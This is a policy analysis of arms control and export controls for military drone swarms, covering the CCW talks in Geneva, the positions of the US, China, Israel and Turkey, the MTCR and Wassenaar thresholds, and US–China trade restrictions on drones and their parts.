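Slow detection makes cheating more attractive. Dasdan notes that rivals who deal with each other repeatedly can keep cooperating if they are patient and detect cheating well enough. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a state receives a payoff of 3 a year if both sides show restraint, 4 if only it arms, and 2 if both arm. Suppose it values each year's payoff at 80 per cent of the previous year's, and its rival will arm permanently after discovering any cheating. The state does better by keeping its promise if the rival would discover cheating within three years, but better by cheating if discovery would take four. Satellite images might reveal a new launch site within months, while a software change could stay hidden until a war.

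### An agreement that failed

A rule can also fail because obeying it is too dangerous. The London Submarine Protocol of 1936 required submarines to put a merchant ship's passengers and crew in a place of safety before sinking it. To do this, a submarine usually had to surface and give up its concealment, while the merchant ship could radio for help or open fire. Germany accepted the protocol but abandoned it early in the Second World War. Within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan.

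A rule that a person must approve every strike would create a similar problem, because jamming the link to the operator could stop a swarm that obeyed the rule but not one that ignored it. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* describes the same worry that a less scrupulous enemy could exploit any limits. States may be more willing to accept a rule that a swarm can follow even when the link fails, such as a limit on the area and duration of an attack, or a ban on autonomous attacks in towns.

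### What outsiders can count

Launchers are the easiest part of a swarm to count. A limit of 20 launch trucks with 48 drones each would cap the first salvo at 960. But soldiers can launch quadcopters such as the Kargu from the ground, and Ukraine hid the drones for Operation Spiderweb in ordinary-looking trucks. A limit on launchers would therefore work much better for truck-launched systems like Atlas than for small drones.

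Drone factories are hard to monitor because satellite images can show a building's size but not how many of the drones made inside are for farmers and how many are for the army. Inspectors could count finished warheads, which have no civilian use, but an army can store them away from the drones and fit them later.

Exercises reveal more about skill. Radar may be able to count the drones, and observers could see whether the remaining drones take over when some drop out. A state that wanted to hide its progress could still rehearse in simulation or with small groups of drones.

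These counts would show how many drones a state could launch, which may be enough for a rival to stop assuming the worst, but they would not show how autonomous the drones are. Dasdan compares AI in general with successful cases of arms control on eight dimensions and judges it less favourable for coordination on most of them.

### Voluntary declarations

In February 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. States that endorse it promise to test military AI thoroughly, to have senior officials oversee the most serious uses, and to be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China had not. The declaration can encourage good practice, but it can't reassure a suspicious rival because it isn't legally binding and provides for no inspections.

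The Netherlands and South Korea began a wider series of meetings, known as REAIM, the same month. At the first, in The Hague, both the United States and China supported a general call for responsible use, while Israel attended but didn't sign. In Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed a more detailed plan, but China didn't. At the third meeting, in Spain in February 2026, neither signed, and only 35 of the 85 countries present did. The two main rivals have therefore found it harder to agree even on non-binding promises.

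### What governments agreed in Geneva

The CCW's expert group met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to prepare elements of a possible agreement. Its final report describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is and calls for human judgment and control, steps to reduce risk, and accountability. To get every state to accept it, the group removed references to reliability, predictability and traceability. Human Rights Watch (2026) calls the report "significantly watered down" but notes that a record number of states supported negotiating binding rules.

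The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states that were ready to negotiate from the text, including 66 of the 128 parties to the CCW. But the CCW works by consensus, so one party can block an agreement even if a large majority supports it.

At the review conference in November, Russian objections defeated a plan to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report. The conference instead asked states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that might create no legal obligations. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also blames US opposition for weakening the result. Stanciuc's *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (2026) reports that the talks will continue until 2028.

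The Science Diplomat treats the same decision as progress in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). Both descriptions are fair. The old mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (CCW, 2025), and the new one is to work on the instrument itself. But any party can still block the text, and even a strong agreement on autonomy might not limit the number of drones. An army could buy 100,000 drones and still comply if people approved the strikes.

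Governments that want a treaty sooner could negotiate one outside the CCW. The UN General Assembly gave them another place to discuss one when it decided to hold talks in New York in 2025 (Klare, 2024, *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*). Singapore's delegate warned in September 2026 that a binding agreement would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building these weapons stayed out. The treaty against landmines has this problem, because Turkey joined it but the United States, China and Israel never did.

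### What the four states want

The United States has become more hostile to new rules. In 2023 it voted for the first General Assembly resolution on lethal autonomous weapons, while China, Israel and Turkey abstained. In 2025 it joined Israel in voting against resolution 80/57, which asked the CCW to complete its work "with a view to future negotiations". China and Turkey abstained again, and Stop Killer Robots (2025) reports that 156 states backed the resolution. At the November conference, the United States proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat. Its delegation had earlier suggested that states voluntarily tell each other how they apply the laws of war to these weapons, which it called a transparency measure. That would be useful, but each state would choose what to reveal.

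Israel told the UN in 2024 that existing law is sufficient and that no rule of international law requires "human control" of weapons. It considers human control one possible way to obey the law rather than an end in itself. So Israel doesn't think the law requires the human confirmation that Elbit promises before a strike. In September 2026 the group Lex International named Israel, the United States, Russia and India among the main opponents of negotiations, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

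Turkey accepted the expert group's report but opposes using it as a step towards a binding treaty. Its delegate said references to human control should not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. Under that reading, an operator could set an area and a time limit and let 20 Kargus find their own targets. A stricter proposal from the ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly. It could rule out the anti-personnel attacks that STM advertises, unless a person chose each target.

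China says that it supports developing new rules by consensus within the CCW. It has also proposed banning some autonomous weapons, but defines them very narrowly. In papers submitted to the CCW in 2018 and 2022, it gave an unacceptable weapon five features:

- it is lethal;
- no human intervenes or has control at any point in its task;
- nobody can stop it once it has started;
- it kills regardless of conditions and targets;
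- it learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

Atlas, as CCTV presents it, has only the first of these features. An operator commands the drones and presumably can recall them. They attacked one vehicle and left two similar ones alone, and nothing suggests that they learn during a mission. Jamming might temporarily make it impossible to stop them, but they would still lack the other features. China could therefore ban every weapon its definition covers and still keep every swarm it has shown.

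CETC's aim of building swarms that learn by themselves is harder to reconcile with the definition, because self-learning is one of the features that China's government finds unacceptable. Such a swarm would still escape a ban if a person could stop it or if it distinguished between targets.

Other governments have used narrow definitions too. Lundgren and Wood point out that in 2017 Britain's defence ministry defined an autonomous system as one that could understand "higher-level intent and direction", and then said it had no fully autonomous weapons.

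The expert group's description is much broader. Its chair explained that a weapon qualifies because of what it "is capable of" doing, whatever its designers intended. If Atlas can find and attack a crewed vehicle without an operator's approval, it would probably qualify even if the PLA always keeps a person in charge. China accepted this description in September 2026, but the report doesn't prohibit all the weapons it describes, so accepting it doesn't commit China to banning Atlas.

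## Could export controls slow the competition?

Export controls can limit which countries buy swarms and delay a rival's access to parts, but they probably can't stop the United States or China from building swarms. Limiting sales and slowing a rival require different controls. If Turkey refused to export swarm software for its Kargu drone, fewer armies would have it, but China's programme would continue unchanged. If China stopped selling motors to American drone makers, it could slow US production but wouldn't prevent swarm sales.

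International agreements mostly serve the first aim. The controls that Washington and Beijing have imposed on each other increasingly serve the second.

### Thresholds designed for missiles

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is an informal group of 35 states that restrict exports of missiles and large drones. The G7 countries founded it in 1987 to keep missiles that could carry nuclear weapons from spreading, so its thresholds are high. Its strictest rules, for Category I, apply to missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Members are expected to refuse most such exports, according to World of Aviation. Category II includes drones that can fly 300 kilometres with a smaller payload, and members decide on these case by case.

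The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states, coordinates controls on conventional arms and on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its dual-use list covers drones that can fly beyond the operator's sight for at least an hour, or for 30 minutes to an hour if they can take off and stay steady in gusts of 46.3 km/h. A separate munitions list covers drones of any size designed for military use.

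| Drone | Payload | Range and flight time | MTCR | Wassenaar dual-use test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perdix | Under 0.3 kg | 20 minutes | Not covered | Not met |
| Kargu | About 1.3 kg | 10 km; just over 30 minutes | Not covered | Met only if it can handle the gusts |
| Armed Thor | About 7 kg | About 50 km; 75 minutes | Not covered | Met |
| Early Coyote | 0.9 kg | About 165 km; 90 minutes | Not covered | Met |
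| K2 | 200 kg | Over 2,000 km; about 10 hours | Category II | Met |
| MQ-9 Reaper | About 1,700 kg | About 1,850 km; up to 27 hours | Category I | Met |

Of the drones discussed here, only the Reaper, a large US aircraft that a crew flies remotely, falls in Category I of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). The category's 500-kilogram payload threshold applies to each drone separately, so a swarm of about 385 Kargus would stay outside Category I even though together they could carry that much.

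The K2 comes closest to the MTCR's 500-kilogram payload threshold, because the threshold applies to what a drone could carry if its maker traded fuel for payload. Of the K2's 800 kilograms, a 500-kilogram payload would leave 300 for the airframe, engine and fuel. That is probably too little, but a somewhat larger version could meet the threshold.

The Wassenaar Arrangement covers far more swarm drones than the Missile Technology Control Regime but requires much less of its members. They exchange information about sales, but each government decides for itself what to export, so no other member could veto a Turkish sale of the Kargu. Russia belongs to both groups, and both work by consensus, so new rules for swarms would need its consent.

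| State | MTCR | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Founding member | Founding member |
| Turkey | Member since 1997 | Founding member |
| Israel | Not a member; has promised to follow the guidelines | Not a member; bases its control lists on Wassenaar's |
| China | Not a member; applied in 2004 without success; says it follows similar rules | Not a member; has its own list |

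### The United States loosens its rules

The United States has been trying to relax the drone rules of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) since 2017. In July 2020 the Trump administration announced that it would stop applying the strictest rules to drones slower than 800 km/h. This followed years of lobbying by American manufacturers, according to Kimball (2020) in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*. On 15 September 2025 the State Department went further, and it now reviews requests for large drones as it would requests for crewed fighter aircraft, according to Kuramitsu (2025) in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*. The Jerusalem Post reported that this opened the way for the sale of more than 100 Reaper drones to Saudi Arabia.

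The change has little direct effect on swarms, since most swarm drones were never in Category I. It could matter more if armies use large drones to carry small ones to distant targets, as China intends with Jiu Tian. But even the old rules allowed many exports. The Turkish TB2 carries only about 150 kilograms, so Turkey could sell it to 36 countries without breaking its MTCR promises.

### If one country refuses, does another sell?

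Supporters of the American change argue that foreign competitors were winning sales that US companies had to turn down. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) presents both this argument and the opposing view that the MTCR's standards work and are worth keeping. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* calls for still looser rules, on the grounds that the spread of American drones to partners is "part of the solution".

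There is decent evidence that refused buyers go elsewhere. Michael Horowitz and two colleagues counted 18 countries that acquired armed drones between 2011 and 2019, and 11 of them had bought from China. The United States had turned down several of these buyers, including Jordan. But the drones they buy instead may be worse. Jordan put its Chinese drones up for sale in 2019, a few years after buying them, so the American refusal may have limited its military capability even though it didn't prevent the purchase.

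One country's export controls achieve much more when the other suppliers refuse the same buyers. If four countries sold a weapon and each independently refused half of all buyers, a buyer would have only a 1 in 16 chance of being refused by all four. If they agreed on which half to refuse, the chance would be 1 in 2.

Some important suppliers will never join the export-control regimes. Udinmwen (2026), in *Most U.S. drone shipments went to Ukraine while Iran’s went to Russia*, cites figures from the Swedish research institute SIPRI that attribute 86 per cent of military drone exports to the United States and Iran. Iran belongs to neither the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) nor the Wassenaar Arrangement. Most of these exports went to Ukraine and Russia, so the figures are consistent with Turkey having many more customers.

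All this research concerns drones that crews fly individually. Nobody has published a similar count for swarm software. Refusing to export that software might work better, at least for now, because fewer companies sell it.

### Washington and Beijing restrict each other

On 22 December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which approves radio equipment for sale in the United States, added all foreign-made drones to its list of security risks. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025) also covers critical parts, including flight controllers, batteries and motors. New foreign models can no longer get approval unless they are exempt. Drones that the Pentagon has cleared or that have enough American content are exempt until the start of 2028.

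On 21 July 2026 the FCC (2026) proposed to stop the import and sale of older foreign models too if they are "military-grade". Its definition includes drones with thermal cameras, drones that weigh at least 55 pounds (25 kilograms), and swarming drones, even those used in light shows. The rule would not apply to federal purchases or to drones that people already own. *The "Military-Grade" Drone Ban* (Timm, 2026) still described it as a proposal on 1 December.

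These are import controls, so they don't deprive the PLA of anything. They could cost Chinese companies income, since DJI makes more than half of the commercial drones sold in the US, but their main purpose is to build up American industry.

China's restrictions are more direct because American factories need Chinese materials and parts:

| Chinese control | What it covers | Latest known status |
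|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Dual-use goods for US military users | Still in force on 24 November 2026 |
| December 2024 | Gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | Ban suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| April 2025 | Seven rare earths, including two used in strong magnets | Licences required |
| October 2025 | Five more rare earths, and some battery and graphite materials | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
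| 22 June 2026 | Dual-use goods for ten US organisations | Took effect at once |
| 5 August 2026 | Listed drones, parts and technology for the United States | Strict review of each export; took effect at once |
| 18 November 2026 | Long-endurance drones, autopilots, some engines and radios, for any country | Licences required |

Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) reports that Beijing suspended the October controls after trade talks but kept the April ones. The ban on sales to the US military also remains in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). World Ports' *Ministry of Commerce* (2026) names Red Cat, which makes drones for the US Army, and the motor maker Aveox among the ten organisations on the June list.

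In August China's commerce ministry said it was retaliating and named the FCC's ban among its reasons (Wu and Leung, 2026, *China announces countermeasures against Washington*). This shows the United States and China reacting to each other more clearly than anything in their swarm programmes does.

The November rules come closest to a control on swarms. According to *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (Chen, 2026), they cover radio equipment that lets one ground station control more than ten aircraft. A buyer could get round this limit by using ten stations with ten drones each, though that would take more operators. The limit would also matter less for a decentralised swarm, which depends less on its ground station.

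The same rules are less strict for ordinary drones. A drone that can fly for between 30 minutes and three hours, and withstand the same gusts as in Wassenaar's test, needs only a simpler certificate for each shipment. As batteries improve, more civilian drones will exceed fixed limits like these, and governments will have to raise the limits or process licences for farm drones.

### AI chips

The United States has restricted sales of its most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2026 it relaxed the policy by agreeing to consider exports of one advanced chip, Nvidia's H200, case by case.

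Export controls on chips such as Nvidia's H200 are poorly suited to slowing drone-swarm programmes. An H200 uses up to 700 watts and is built for data centres, while a small drone needs a processor that uses a few tens of watts at most. Ukraine's military intelligence found one such low-power processor, Nvidia's Jetson Orin, in Russia's V2U drone. Restricting the H200 could slow the development of large models that interpret spoken orders or help plan a campaign, but software that recognises tanks can be small enough to train on a few ordinary graphics cards.

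### Canada's cameras and the TB2

The TB2 originally found its targets with a Canadian camera, the Wescam MX-15D. Canada froze new permits for arms exports to Turkey in October 2019, after Turkish troops entered northern Syria, but later made an exception for the cameras. It suspended the camera permits in October 2020 because of reports that Azerbaijan was using TB2s against Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh. In April 2021 it cancelled 29 permits after concluding that Turkey had broken its assurances about where the technology would go. The Canadian owner of Rotax, the Austrian company that made the TB2's engine, also stopped deliveries to countries "with unclear usage".

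In November 2020, about a month after Canada suspended the permits, a TB2 fired a missile using a Turkish camera, ASELSAN's CATS. A month was far too short for ASELSAN to have developed the camera in response. The suspension probably led Baykar to adopt a replacement that was nearly ready, and may have delayed some deliveries. It is less clear how fully Turkish engines have replaced the Austrian one.

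Canada began considering applications to export to Turkey again in January 2024, after Turkey approved Sweden's membership of NATO. By then the control was more useful for bargaining with Turkey than for limiting the TB2, which was selling well. A similar refusal would limit the Kargu even less, because many more companies make the small cameras it needs.

### The Harpy and China

In the 1990s Israel sold China the Harpy, a truck-launched loitering munition that waits for an enemy radar to switch on and then dives at it. China sent some back to Israel for work in 2004. The Pentagon believed Israel was upgrading the weapons and wanted Israel to keep them. Israel said it was only doing maintenance. The United States suspended Israel from parts of the F-35 fighter programme until August 2005, when Israel agreed to consult it about military sales to China. Israel passed a stricter export law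 in 2007.

China already had the design when the American pressure came, and by 2017 it was displaying a very similar drone, the ASN-301. But the pressure probably denied China the upgrade and later Israeli models, so Chinese engineers had to make their own improvements. That may have delayed them by a few years, though it also gave them experience they wouldn't have gained by buying from Israel.

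The pressure worked on Israel because Israel badly wanted the F-35. The United States couldn't use the same threat to restrict Turkey's exports today, because it already removed Turkey from the F-35 programme in 2019 for buying Russian air defences.

### Foreign parts in Russian and Iranian drones

Iran has been under sanctions for decades, but its drones still contain many Western electronics. In 2022 Conflict Armament Research, a British group that traces weapons, took apart Iranian drones used in Ukraine and found more than 500 foreign parts, 82 per cent of them made by US companies. Many were ordinary components that distributors sell worldwide, so the manufacturers often did not know who the final buyer was.

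Sanctions have not stopped Russia from building its own version of the Shahed in large numbers. Ukraine's air force counted more than 6,000 launches of attack drones and decoys in July 2025, compared with a few hundred in a typical month of 2023. The sanctions may have raised the price or lowered the quality of some parts, but they mainly changed where Russia buys them. Russia obtained nearly 90 per cent of its restricted technology from China, up from 80 per cent a year earlier, according to Bloomberg figures in The Moscow Times' *China Tightens Export Controls on Drone Parts Used by Russia* (2026).

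This gives Beijing more power over Russian drone production than Western governments have. China's new controls cover aircraft engines of more than 16 kilowatts, and the Shahed's engine produces about 37. Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, thanked China for the rules but said they leave out some critical parts.

The effect of export controls depends heavily on whether China enforces them. In 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese engines for another Russian attack drone had crossed the border labelled as "industrial refrigeration units". Since June 2026 Chinese customs has asked exporters for more technical details and a statement on whether their goods are controlled, according to MLex's *China customs administration issues drone-export declaration requirements* (2026). These requirements will make mislabelling harder if officials check what exporters declare.

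### Which inputs can anyone control?

A control works best on something that few suppliers make and buyers can't easily replace:

| Input | How easy to control | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Airframes | Hard | Workshops everywhere can use plastic, foam and carbon fibre |
| Motors | Possible for a few years | China dominates production, but others can build factories |
| Batteries | Possible for a few years | China makes more than three-quarters of the world's lithium-ion batteries |
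| Thermal cameras | Fairly easy for advanced models | There are fewer makers, and many lenses need germanium |
| Small processors | Hard | Cars, cameras and robots use similar chips |
| Software and trained models | Very hard once they have leaked | Anyone with a copy can make another |

China has the strongest position in motors and batteries. Global Rift reports that China refines more than 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, and Hosford considers it far ahead of other countries in producing batteries. In October 2024 China put sanctions on Skydio, the largest American drone maker, which then had to ration customers to one battery per drone. Skydio expected to wait until the following spring for new suppliers. A delay of about six months could be serious in a war, but American companies also learned from the episode not to depend on a Chinese supplier.

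Restricting raw materials would give China less control over drone production than its share of refining suggests. The Pentagon's plan for 340,000 small drones would require 1.36 million motors if each drone had four. Assuming 10 grams of magnets per motor, the programme would need less than 14 tonnes. China exported more than 50,000 tonnes of rare-earth magnets in 2024, so the Pentagon could stockpile enough for the whole programme fairly easily. It would be much harder to find factories outside China that can make more than a million motors cheaply enough for a $3,000 drone.

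There are no public figures on how many American drones have been delayed by a lack of Chinese parts. The Pentagon missed its Replicator goal for other documented reasons. In the short run, Chinese controls could make the Pentagon's newer targets harder to reach. Over several years, they will probably make American manufacturers less dependent on Chinese parts, because both the Chinese and American governments are now giving those manufacturers reasons to buy elsewhere.

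The United States already restricts exports of swarm software through the US Munitions List, which covers flight-control systems that let drones coordinate with each other. A licence requirement can stop an American company from selling a finished product to a hostile army, but it can't do much to stop the spread of published methods, such as auctions for assigning tasks to drones, or of a trained model copied to a memory card.

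Governments have a better chance of controlling the support that suppliers provide after a sale. A buyer of swarm software would need frequent updates to cope with new jammers and decoys. If the supplier stopped sending them, the swarm might still fly well on a test range but perform badly against an enemy that had adapted. The supplier's leverage would last only until the buyer's own engineers learned to write the updates or another company took over.
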